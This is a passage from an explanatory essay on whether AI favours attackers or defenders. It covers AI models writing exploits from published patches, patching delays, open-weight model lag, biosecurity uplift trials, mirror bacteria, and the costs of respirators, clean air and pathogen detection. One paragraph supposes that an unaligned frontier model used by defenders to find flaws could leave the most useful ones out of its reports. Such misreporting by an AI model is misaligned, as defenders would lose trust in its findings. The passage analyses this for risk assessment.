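A security patch protects a system only once it is installed, and publishing it can help attackers because the changed code shows where the flaw was. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly Anthropic's models could turn published patches into working attacks. For one component of Firefox, Mythos Preview produced its first working attack in just under an hour and eight within about 12 hours. The researchers tested that component separately from the rest of the browser, which made the task easier than a real attack. On Windows, the model produced eight attacks for about $2,000 each.

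Firefox installs its own updates, which makes it close to a best case for the defender, but repairs were still public for a median of 19 days before their release to users. An update typically takes seven days to reach 90% of the computers enrolled in one of Microsoft's managed update services. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* quotes an official from ARPA-H, the US health research agency that helped run the AI Cyber Challenge, as saying that health care takes 491 days on average to patch a flaw, against 60 to 90 days in other sectors.

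| Event | Time taken |
|---|---|
| First working attack by an AI model, from a published Firefox repair | under 1 hour |
| Working attack by a real attacker, from the disclosure of a critical flaw | 9 hours |
| Patch reaches 90% of managed Windows computers | 7 days |
| Firefox repair goes from publication to release | 19 days |
| Average patching time outside health care | 60–90 days |
| Average patching time in health care | 491 days |

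The nine-hour case comes from Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), where a researcher says the attacker then went after government customers. That incident was chosen because it was fast, but averages across many incidents also show that attackers move quickly. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports Google's estimates of the mean time to exploitation, which fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024 and minus seven in 2025. A negative number means that, on average, attackers used a flaw before a patch for it existed. A few flaws used secretly for months could lower the average a lot, so a negative mean doesn't show that most attacks now come before the patch.

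Defenders have sped up too, but not enough. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) uses more than a billion records of how organizations dealt with flaws that attackers were known to be using, and concludes that defenders are working harder than ever and still falling behind.

Faster patching can't solve the whole problem if many attacks begin before a patch exists. Xiao and colleagues think a more durable answer is to reduce the number of flaws, for instance by rewriting critical software in programming languages that rule out common errors. This is a general countermeasure, like an air filter, and they conclude that it could greatly reduce the openings for attack without removing all of them.

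### Economies of scale for both sides

A $6,600 repair that reaches 100 million devices costs less than a hundredth of a cent per device. Mozilla's repairs went to hundreds of millions of users. Few other defenses cost this little per person protected.

Where patches aren't installed automatically, the cost again grows with the number of devices. If each of those 100 million devices took ten minutes of a technician's time at $30 an hour, installing the patch would cost $500 million, or about 75,000 times as much as writing it. Industrial controllers and medical devices often aren't patched automatically. According to Xiao and colleagues, many of them run software that only the manufacturer can change, can be updated only at fixed times, or have to stay running. These machines would also do people the most direct harm if they failed.

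Attackers also benefit from scale, since an attack written once works on every machine that still has the flaw. If a patch reaches 90% of 100 million devices in a week, 10 million remain vulnerable. AI makes both patches and attacks easier to write, so getting patches onto the last machines becomes more important, and this is the step AI has done least to speed up.

A repair cost about $6,600 in DARPA's final and an attack on Windows cost about $2,000, which at face value implies a defense ratio of a little over 3. A side with 99% of the world's resources could afford a ratio 30 times as high. But the comparison is very rough, because the two tests used different software and the Windows attacks began from flaws that somebody else had already found and repaired. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* mentions that published cost estimates for offensive cyber operations differ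 by a factor of a million, so any single ratio is weak evidence. Still, none of these measurements suggests that a wealthy defender would run out of money. A shortage of time is more likely, as with the Patriot missiles.

### Organizations that patch late or never

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that well-defended companies are a poor guide to how secure other organizations are. The organizations it calls "leading-edge" take security risks seriously and can change their defenses quickly. Google, for example, has used AI to find a flaw in a widely used database program and get it fixed before release. "Trailing-edge" organizations run old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. In a British government survey that the paper cites, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19%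 had given staff any security training in the past year.

According to the paper, so many of these organizations have survived because skilled attackers are scarce and an attack has to earn more than it costs. Most poorly defended organizations were therefore never worth attacking, and their managers reasonably bet that nobody would try. This account fits figures from the security company Rapid7, whose *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* puts confirmed exploitation of serious new flaws at only 0.8% of disclosures in 2025, although that was at least eight times the rate in 2022. As AI takes over the skilled work, the cost of each attack falls and many more targets become worth attacking. The paper predicts that trailing-edge organizations will spend more on defense, but mostly after they have suffered serious damage.

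An unaligned AI would be a worse opponent than the criminals in this argument because it wouldn't have to make a profit. Having no money to pay extortionists protects a small water utility from them, but not from an attacker that wants to cut off the town's water. The threat of prison, which the paper says also limits the number of attacks, wouldn't deter an AI either.

On the other hand, the obstacle here is mainly incentives, and an aligned side that wanted to keep people alive could pay for the work itself. The paper cites a projection that organizations would spend $213 billion on cybersecurity in 2025, less than 0.2% of world output. Ten times that would still be less than the world's military spending. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that Congress fund security work for open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber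 Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, adds that developers of critical infrastructure software may lack both money and access to the strongest models.

Money would not remove every delay. A hospital can't switch off a ventilator in use to update it, and some old equipment has no update to install, so the hospital has to disconnect or replace it. A defender could do that gradually if it started years before an attack, but not if it started on the day of the attack.

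### How long a lead lasts

Defenders can prepare while they have abilities that attackers lack. One measure of that period is how far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring or safeguards, are behind the best closed models. On October 16, 2026, *Open-weight models*, a page from the research group Epoch AI, estimated that gap at six to seven months for cyber tasks. That summer, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), had found that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

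In June, Xiao and colleagues reported how well Mythos Preview could turn published fixes into attacks. By the end of October, Epoch AI had shown that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could do this for six Firefox releases before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 per release.

A lead of six or seven months is ample time to patch a managed fleet of Windows computers. It is more than twice the average patching time in most sectors, but less than half of the 491 days that health care takes. Those times also exclude finding the flaw and writing the repair. Project Glasswing was an attempt to use this kind of lead. Nearly seven months after it began, maintainers had repaired about an eighth of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. The experts Axios interviewed expect that, over the next two to three years, attackers will start to automate before defenders benefit from AI.

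In response, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts the company's usual deadline for making a severe flaw public from 90 days to 30, starting with flaws it reports in January 2027. The shorter deadline pushes developers to act before attackers find the flaw. It could also expose users of projects that can't keep up, though the policy allows short extensions for developers who are making progress.

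This lead time doesn't help against an attacker that has a frontier model or is one. Epoch AI estimated how long an ability takes to reach people who depend on publicly downloadable models. An unaligned AI at the frontier would have the ability on the first day, perhaps before any defender did. It might be the model that defenders were using to look for flaws, and could leave the most useful ones out of its reports.

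A small lead for the attacker could matter a great deal. In the Firefox test, Mythos Preview produced eight working attacks and the next-best Claude model only two. Mythos Preview also helped Mozilla find 271 flaws to fix in one version of the browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier model had found two versions before. A defender who had fixed everything the earlier model could find would still have been exposed to an attacker with the later one. These results also don't suggest that Firefox was close to running out of flaws, despite its expert staff and decades of testing.

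Over a longer period, the experts in the Axios article expect AI to find and repair flaws before attackers can use them, and to write new code without security flaws. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also thinks that mature cybersecurity favors the defender. Both predictions describe the later stage of offensive-then-defensive scaling. Competitors found 37% of the planted flaws in DARPA's semifinal and 86% in the final, which shows how fast the defender's coverage can grow. Whether it will grow fast enough depends on whether defenders or attackers have the stronger model in the meantime.

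### From computers to bodies

Software defense is cheap largely because a server can send the same repair to hundreds of millions of machines at almost no cost per copy. An AI might design a vaccine as quickly as it writes a patch, but someone would then have to test it, manufacture billions of doses and administer them. When AI made software flaws easy to find, the delays moved to review, repair and installation. The equivalent steps in medicine require manufacturing and delivery, so they would probably take longer than the software delays measured here.

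Attackers lose free copying too when they move from software to the physical world. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that a cyberattack needs only a laptop, while making a new biological weapon requires access to a laboratory. Attackers also have to make and deliver each chemical weapon or drone. A contagious pathogen is the exception because it copies itself inside the people it infects. In such an attack, only the attacker keeps the advantage of free copying.

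Damage to computers is also easier to reverse. A hospital that loses its records to an attack can restore them from a backup, and a company can replace a ruined server. Software defenders can therefore let some attacks through and recover afterward, whereas deaths are permanent. Covering 90% of a fleet of computers within a week is a good result, but if masks or vaccines reached people at that rate, 800 million would still be unprotected after a week.

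## Evidence from biology

A pathogen is a microbe, such as a virus or bacterium, that causes disease. Contagious pathogens combine two properties that no other weapon has: they multiply on their own, and they leave machines untouched. Drones and missiles don't multiply, and malicious software multiplies but threatens the attacker's own computers. (Calculations without a named source are this reference's own.)

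### Why damage is not proportional to spending

The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of people whom each infected person goes on to infect. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and dies out if it stays below 1. While almost everyone can still catch the disease, I₀ initial infections lead to

I₀ × Rⁿ

new infections in the nth round of transmission. Suppose that R is 3 and each round takes five days, which is close to early estimates for COVID-19. Starting from one person, the formula reaches eight billion after about 21 rounds, or three and a half months. (Real outbreaks slow down before that, as people become immune or stay at home.) Starting from 1,000 people saves only about six rounds. An attacker who made the initial release 1,000 times as large would gain about a month.

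A larger release also makes little difference to how many people fall ill in the end. In the standard textbook model, people mix at random and nobody catches the disease twice. The share of people who eventually catch it, z, then satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−Rz).

To stop the outbreak from growing, the defender has to block a share of transmission equal to 1 − 1/R. This share doesn't depend on the size of the release, as long as the release is small compared with the population.

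| Reproduction number | Share who catch the disease if nobody responds | Share of transmission the defender must block |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | 33% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 94% | 67% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 90% |

Measles is among the most contagious diseases known, with a reproduction number that textbooks usually put between 12 and 18. Stopping its spread requires blocking 92% to 94% of transmission. Natural diseases suggest what a defender has to be ready for, though an engineered disease might be worse.

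The attacker's budget doesn't affect either of the last two columns. For any one pathogen, the defender's task depends on how contagious the disease is and how many people need protection, so the cost is bounded, though it may be large.

Defending against a pathogen may cost far more than making one, but a rich defender could easily pay for it once. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a 2025 blog post, suggests that making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and response teams cost billions. If the figures were $500,000 and $5 billion, the defense ratio would be 10,000. That is about a hundred times the highest ratio that a side with 99% of the world's resources could sustain, but $5 billion is less than 0.2% of a year's military spending worldwide.

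Defense becomes hard to afford if the attacker can keep repeating the attack. If every new pathogen required its own $5 billion response, 1,000 of them would cost the attacker $500 million and the defender $5 trillion, or about 4% of a year's world output. Responding to 10,000 would take more than 40%. A defense that worked against all of them, such as clean indoor air, would cost the same however many pathogens the attacker made.

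### How quickly people have responded to outbreaks

The SARS outbreak of 2002–2003 infected about 8,000 people and killed nearly 800. Health workers ended it within eight months, without a vaccine, by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. This worked largely because people with SARS were most infectious after they became visibly ill. The virus that causes COVID-19 had a similar reproduction number, but people often passed it on before they felt sick, and the same measures failed to contain it in most countries. So the reproduction number alone doesn't determine how hard a disease is to stop.

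COVID-19 is the best-documented case of a fast vaccine. These are the dates for the vaccine that the American company Moderna developed with US government scientists:

| Event | Date | Days since scientists published the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists publish the virus's genome | January 10, 2020 | 0 |
| Moderna settles the vaccine's design | January 13, 2020 | 3 |
| First volunteer receives a dose | March 16, 2020 | 66 |
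| Final-stage trial begins | July 27, 2020 | 199 |
| US regulators authorize the vaccine | December 18, 2020 | 343 |
| Half the world's population has had a dose of some COVID-19 vaccine | Early November 2021 | About 660 |

No earlier vaccine against a new disease had come close to this speed. Even so, the World Health Organization estimates that nearly 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic. When half the world's people had received a first dose, only about 4% of people in low-income countries had.

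Design took only three of the 343 days before authorization, because scientists had spent years studying related viruses and already knew which part of the virus to copy.

### Which steps AI could shorten

A faster vaccine designer would have saved almost no time against COVID-19, but it could save decades on a disease for which nobody knows how to make a vaccine. Scientists identified HIV in the early 1980s and still have no vaccine for it. *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that many viruses have no cure.

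AI has made progress on this part of the problem. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes AI-designed proteins that attach to their targets about as tightly as antibody drugs do. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that proteins designed by a Google DeepMind system bound to seven targets 3 to 300 times more strongly than proteins from earlier methods did. Another system produced more stable versions of a surface protein from H5N1 bird flu, and laboratory tests confirmed that they were more stable. A stable surface protein is useful for vaccines because it gives the immune system a clear target.

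An AI that could design a replacement antibody in a day would also help when a virus changes. By early 2023, every antibody treatment that US regulators had authorized against the COVID-19 virus had lost its authorization because new variants escaped it. But tight binding in a laboratory is only a drug's first requirement, and none of these results measured protection in people.

Intelligence can help much less with the later steps. In its final trial, Moderna enrolled about 30,000 people, gave half of them a placebo, and waited for enough participants to catch the virus. The two doses were four weeks apart, and better analysis can't make volunteers fall ill sooner. Regulators could save months by letting researchers deliberately infect volunteers, or by authorizing a vaccine without a large trial. Either would mean accepting more risk, though regulators might be more willing to do so if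 an AI's safety predictions had proved reliable.

AI could design simpler production methods and run factories with robots, but those factories can help in the first weeks of an outbreak only if somebody builds them beforehand. Then people have to accept the vaccine. COVID-19 vaccine doses were plentiful in the United States by the middle of 2021, yet about a fifth of the population had not had one in 2023. An attacker doesn't need anyone's consent, but an aligned AI that respects the people it serves presumably wouldn't inject them against their will. It could still explain the evidence and answer their questions.

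In 2021, the G7 governments backed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. If each round of transmission takes five days, 100 days is 20 rounds. At a reproduction number of 3, one initial case would lead to about 3.5 billion new infections in the twentieth round if nothing slowed the spread. If early measures such as masks and distancing blocked 60% of transmission, the reproduction number would fall to 1.2, and the twentieth round would bring about 38 new infections. Even a 100-day vaccine would arrive too late against a fast-spreading disease unless such measures had already slowed transmission.

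### The claim that biology favors the attacker

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite one study suggesting that "offence is currently favoured, and AI may tilt this balance further." Elsewhere in the report, they write that the balance between offensive and defensive uses of AI remains uncertain.

The one study is *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, which Casey Aveggio and three colleagues published at RAND in 2025. According to *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, which summarizes it, the study identifies five broad asymmetries. Four favor the attacker:

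- Pathogens multiply faster than people can develop and distribute treatments.
- Attacks cost far less than defenses.
- The attacker can choose one pathogen out of more than 1,500 that infect humans, as well as the time and place, while the defender has to prepare for all of them.
- The attacker can fail and try again, while one failure by the defender could be catastrophic.

The fifth favors the defender. Governments, universities and drug companies have more money, better equipment and open access to science, while attackers have to work in secret. According to the summary, this advantage could shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI makes it easier to use.

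This list of considerations is reasonable, but it isn't a measurement, and the study isn't mainly about AI. The International AI Safety Report's sentence therefore shouldn't count as a second, independent finding that attackers have the advantage.

The five points also apply differently to a contest between two AIs. The defender's one advantage, better resources, is much larger if the aligned side has 99% of the world's wealth. An attacker that has to stay hidden has less freedom to fail, because a failed attack could reveal that it exists. A single failure doesn't always defeat the defender, as the SARS outbreak shows. But how fast pathogens spread and how many are possible remain serious problems for even a very rich defender.

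The defender can also use its resources to control supplies. Chan and colleagues describe DNA synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order, as the point where a digital design becomes a physical thing. Suppliers can screen orders for dangerous sequences. An aligned side that owned most of these suppliers could monitor nearly every order without having to know what disease to expect. However, many screening systems look for similarity to known threats, so they may miss new designs. Small machines also now let laboratories make DNA themselves.

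### Trials of AI help for novices

Most research on whether AI helps attackers has tested people with little training. The largest laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly divided 153 novices into two groups. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading AI models of mid-2025 with certain safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus, without making anything dangerous.

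Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through the procedures. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large benefit for novices unlikely, but it can't distinguish a moderate benefit from none.

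So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Outside experts had expected many more to succeed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasts were 27% success with AI and 12% without. Both groups of novices said YouTube was the most useful resource, perhaps because watching someone do a procedure teaches more than reading about it.

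AI helps novices much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 47 people with a scientific background and 10 without on eight sets of biology problems. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did even better alone.

AI companies have run their own tests. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how much two models helped novices with a written plan, and concludes that neither offered material help. But the company says the trial was small, included one extreme result and wasn't statistically significant. Comparing two models also can't show whether either helps more than having no AI. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on written plans with a model's help and 0.37 with only the internet, though no plan was fully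 workable.

According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. The companies lacked proof that the models were safe, but their decisions shouldn't count as evidence that the models were dangerous.

Large samples are hard to get. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which researchers invited over 7,000 people and got 527 usable teams. They had to divide these teams among four weapon types and three experimental conditions, which left an average of about 44 teams per group.

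### An AI that doesn't rely on novices

An unaligned AI would be a very different attacker from a student with a chatbot. It would understand the science itself, could work for months without tiring, and might use robots or hire or deceive skilled people. Novices failed in the laboratory mainly because they struggled with the physical work, so their failure is weak evidence about what such an AI could do.

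Tests of AI on its own are more relevant. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Chan and colleagues report that o3 scored 43.8% on that test, compared with 22.1% for the experts. The UK's AI Security Institute has found that AI can outperform biologists with PhDs at troubleshooting. These are written tests, so they measure advice rather than lab results.

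Some AI systems now direct laboratory equipment. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which a robot following instructions written by an AI model assembled DNA correctly, and another system in which robots grew cells about as well as people do. So the physical barrier that held back the novices may not last, though an attacker would still need the robots, the materials and a place to use them unnoticed.

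Chan and colleagues also report that nobody has published a lab-confirmed case of AI designing a new human pathogen. The closest result is 16 working viruses that infect bacteria, which AI designed starting from a known virus. Follow-up work suggests that such designs work only when they stay fairly close to existing viruses. A pathogen that could kill most people would also have to combine several properties, including efficient spread, severe disease and resistance to treatment. NTI adds that current models are poor at predicting how mutations change a virus. This limits both attackers who want to design a virus and defenders who want to anticipate one.

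No one has observed a capable AI attacking or defending a population. Because of legal and ethical limits, researchers test harmless substitutes, and Bengio and colleagues note that governments keep much of the relevant data secret. The trials on attack measure separate steps, usually with a person doing the work. The evidence on defense is even narrower and consists mostly of designed molecules. It includes no trial of how much sooner a health ministry with AI would detect or end an outbreak.

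### Mirror bacteria

The hardest case in published risk assessments is the mirror bacterium, an organism that doesn't exist but that scientists might one day make. Many biological molecules can come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from one form and its proteins from one form. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. It couldn't evolve from existing life, because every molecule would have to switch at once.

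Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and that nobody should make them. Some of the 38 researchers had hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most were initially skeptical of the danger.

Their reasoning starts from the fact that many immune defenses recognize invaders by fitting molecules together, as a hand fits a glove. A mirror molecule may not fit. In one important step, the body cuts an invader's proteins into pieces and displays them to other immune cells. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and don't reliably trigger antibody production.

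Bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it couldn't clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply without any special adaptation to humans, and could infect an unusually wide range of species. Plant immune systems are less studied but seem to have similar limitations, so crops might be vulnerable too.

Mirror bacteria might also persist outdoors. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect them, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would have trouble using some nutrients, but they could use those with no left or right form as well as any other bacterium. The group worried that mirror bacteria could spread through soil and water and expose people repeatedly. Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that the bacteria could disrupt food chains and cause mass extinctions.

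Reducing the reproduction number below 1 ends an outbreak that spreads only between people, but infections continue if people also catch the disease from their surroundings. Similarly, stored food is not a lasting solution if farmland never becomes safe again.

The assessment considered antibiotics designed for mirror bacteria, resistant crops, and mirror versions of the viruses that kill bacteria. It judged all of them very unlikely to stop the bacteria from spreading globally, mainly because people couldn't deploy them across whole ecosystems. They might protect limited areas.

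These conclusions rest on reasoning from known biology and experiments with individual molecules, and some scientists doubt parts of them. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarizes a workshop held at the request of a nonprofit that several of the 2024 authors advise. Participants said that significant evidence needed to judge the threat was missing. They disagreed about how the immune system would respond and whether mirror organisms could survive in nature. One suggested that natural barriers might prevent anyone from creating a mirror organism that could reproduce. Participants spoke as individuals, and the workshop didn't seek a consensus.

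Estimates of when mirror life could be created are also rough. The 2024 group thought the ability to create it was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, report that experts think it could happen within a few decades. An AI that greatly accelerated biological research might shorten either estimate, and the danger to plants and animals wouldn't deter an unaligned AI.

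If the 2024 assessment is right, defending people against mirror bacteria might mean maintaining sealed buildings with clean air, water and indoor farms forever. People could survive in them because filters, heat and bleach work whether a microbe's molecules are left- or right-handed. A side with most of the world's resources might manage this for a few thousand people, but protecting all eight billion would mean replacing open-air farming. Wild ecosystems would still be at risk.

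Kalra and colleagues put prevention first and treat countermeasures as limited backup plans. They argue that action must come before the first mirror organism exists, because containment and defense may be impossible after that, and they expect few reliable warning signs. They recommend that governments monitor research that could lead to mirror life and agree not to create it. An unaligned AI wouldn't keep such an agreement, so the aligned side would have to find its laboratory in time.

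## What it would cost to protect everyone

General countermeasures such as masks and air filters have to reach every person and building, so their cost depends mainly on the size of the population. *Fundamental limits on taming infectious disease epidemics* (2025) gives a formula for the cost of controlling an outbreak that includes a fixed cost and a term c₄Nu, where N is the population size, c₄ is the cost per person of measures such as masks and closures, and u is how heavily the population relies on them. Neither the fixed cost nor this term grows when an attacker spends more.

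World output is about $115 trillion a year, going by SIPRI's figures for military spending. That is roughly $14,000 for each of eight billion people, so a measure that costs $140 per person takes about 1% of a year's output. (Calculations without a named source are this reference's own.)

### Respirators

*The four pillars*, an essay by the biosecurity grantmaker Andrew Snyder-Beattie, compares five kinds of breathing protection. A protection factor of 100 means that 1% of particles get through. The last column gives the cost of equipping eight billion people for six months, as a share of one year's world output.

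| Equipment | Protection factor | Cost per person per day | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Under 10 | $0.05–$0.10 | About 0.1% |
| Disposable N95 mask | 10–100 | $0.25–$0.50 | 0.3–0.6% |
| Elastomeric respirator | 100–1,000 or more | $0.10–$0.50 | 0.1–0.6% |
| Powered respirator with a fan | About 10,000 | $5–$15 | 6–19% |
| Sealed suit with its own air supply | About 1 million | $50–$100 | 63–126% |

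The elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber or silicone mask with replaceable filters, is by far the best value. Anything stronger costs at least ten times as much. If the masks also filter exhaled air, two people wearing them get a combined protection factor of 100 × 100, or 10,000. According to the essay, a person with measles infects at most about one other person every four minutes in an ordinary workplace. With both people masked, the same exposure would take several weeks of continuous work.

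Published prices for reusable respirators are fairly close together. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* gives $20 to $40 each. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) recommended that the US government buy a first 200,000 for about $10 million, or $50 each, and *Estimating the costs of pandemic-proofing the EU* allows €60 per person with spare filters. Snyder-Beattie told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he was reasonably confident of getting the price down to $10. Over a 20-year shelf life, that would be 50 cents per person per year.

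The 20-year figure may be optimistic, since the Federation of American Scientists expects the masks to keep for ten years and the filters for five. The federation estimates the cost at about $3 per worker per year. Even at that price, covering everyone alive would cost $24 billion a year, or 0.02% of world output.

So money isn't the reason most people don't have a mask. In 2022 the US national stockpile held about 540 million disposable masks, enough to give 50 million essential workers one a day for less than 11 days. Factories couldn't quickly make up the difference, partly because they would be short of workers. American planners expect up to 40% of workers to stay away in an extreme pandemic. The masks would therefore have to be stored near their users before an attack. One reader of *The four pillars* doubted that any agency could meet the essay's target of delivering tens of millions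 of them within 24 hours.

Wearing the masks is also harder than buying them. Beards break the seal, and everyone has to take the mask off to eat. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that his team still had to find out how well the masks fit after eight or ten hours of wear.

### Cleaner air

People who take off their masks need clean air. Engineers measure air cleaning in air changes per hour, where one air change removes as many germs as replacing all the air in the room once. A building can bring in outdoor air, filter its indoor air, or kill germs with ultraviolet light. Far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light, appears to be safe to shine on people.

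*Exploring far-UVC*, a post about a report by the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity, describes a 2022 test in which far-UVC reduced airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98.4%, equivalent to 184 air changes per hour. US health authorities recommend at least five in workplaces.

Cleaning indoor air reduces transmission across a population much less than it reduces airborne pathogens in a single chamber, because people also meet in untreated places and infect each other at close range. The best estimate of the overall effect, from 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities' *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks*, is that ideal air cleaning in every public building in the United States would cut the spread of respiratory disease by 30% to 75%, with a median of 52.5%, or a factor of about 2.

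The same report puts the cost at $120 billion to $420 billion, or roughly $350 to $1,240 per American. At that price per person, treating the world's public buildings would cost $2.8 trillion to $9.9 trillion, or 2% to 9% of one year's global output. The per-person figure is probably too high for countries with less indoor space per person, but it leaves out homes.

Prices vary a lot between methods. *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped?* mentions an unpublished study in which one air change per hour cost about $136 by ventilation and $14 by ultraviolet light. In *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration*, Jeff Kaufman compares a cheap far-UVC lamp with the best filter he could find. In a small room, each costs $53 per hourly air change over five years. But the filter is so loud at full speed that people tend to unplug it, and running it at half speed doubles its price per air change.

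In a hall with about 19 times as much air, the lamp costs $316 per hourly air change and the half-speed filter costs $2,035. The filter's cost rises in proportion to the volume of air, while the lamp's cost per cubic meter falls by about two-thirds because its light travels farther before it hits a wall. Ultraviolet light is therefore cheapest per cubic meter in large shared rooms.

An attacker could pick or design a microbe that tolerates the light from lamps. Kaufman's model of the small room gives a median of 11.6 air changes per hour across 25 bacteria and viruses, but the results range from 0.4 to 44 depending on the microbe. Filters trap particles whatever their biology, so a defender would want both filters and lamps.

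For emergencies, Snyder-Beattie suggests triethylene glycol, a vapor that kills airborne germs and that the gas industry already uses in bulk. He told 80,000 Hours that glycol vapors might reduce germs about 30-fold in a building with normal air flow. *The four pillars* estimates that current US production could treat all US industrial buildings around the clock, and perhaps every building if ventilation were low. The vapor seems very safe to breathe, though Snyder-Beattie wants more studies of long exposure.

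Clean air also has benefits when there is no attack. Brown University Pandemic Center's *State Guide for Clean Indoor Air* (2025) says it can reduce respiratory disease by up to 80% and save workplaces up to $38 billion. Those are upper limits, but even a fraction of them would pay back part of the cost. Governments have still been slow to act. An earlier version of the report by 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities describes a US pandemic plan that didn't pass, which would have set aside $3.1 billion for better masks and buildings combined, a small fraction of what improving the buildings alone would cost.

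### Early detection

Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample of sewage or a nasal swab, so it can reveal a microbe that nobody was looking for. In October 2025, Snyder-Beattie expected that by the end of that year a project he funds would be able to spot a new pathogen before 1% of a population had caught it. *The four pillars* aims for 0.1%, for less than about $100 million a year. That is under a millionth of world output, and it is mostly a shared cost, since one warning serves everybody.

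Earlier warnings quickly become expensive. Finding a disease when a tenth as many people have it takes about ten times as much sequencing. If infections double every three days, spending ten times as much brings the warning only ten days earlier. Compared with spending $100 million a year, spending $1 billion would bring it ten days earlier, $10 billion 20 days and $100 billion 30 days. Even $100 billion a year is less than 0.1% of world output.

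Slowing the disease is a cheaper way to gain time. A disease that doubles every three days takes about 27 days to spread from 0.1% of the population to half of it. If masks and clean air stretched the doubling time to six days, detection at 0.1% would come about 54 days before the disease reached half the population, and each tenfold increase in sequencing would gain 20 days instead of ten.

A warning is useful only if people act on it. One reader of the essay asked how many people would take drastic precautions because something that caused no symptoms was multiplying in the sewage.

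### Buterin's 18-fold reduction

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) roughly estimates the combined effect of several of these measures. He suggests that better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediately telling infected people to isolate by a factor of 3, and mildly boosting the airways' immune defenses by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. He gives a range of 10 to 20 and concludes that even measles could no longer spread.

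Measles is a hard test because each case would otherwise infect 12 to 18 people, by the usual estimates. An 18-fold cut in transmission would leave the reproduction number at 1, the threshold for sustained spread, if the starting figure is 18, and the disease would die out easily if it is 12. An engineered disease with a reproduction number of 25 would still spread.

The fourfold figure for clean air looks high, since it is the most optimistic end of the American estimate and the median is about 2. Buterin was more cautious in an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, where he suggested that clean air might bring a reproduction number of 18 down to nine or less. If clean air cuts the reproduction number by a factor of 2, the three measures together cut it by a factor of 9, which brings the worst case of measles down to 2. At that level, about 80% of people would eventually catch the disease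 if nothing else stopped it.

The threefold cut from isolation depends on devices that detect an infection within hours and on infected people then staying home. Buterin says these devices are under development. He also says his biological arguments don't cover mirror life or tiny killer drones.

An even bigger problem is coverage, because the factors multiply fully only where all three measures are in place. Suppose that 80% of contacts happen where people get the full 18-fold reduction, and that the other 20% are unprotected. The transmission that remains is

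0.8/18 + 0.2 ≈ 0.244,

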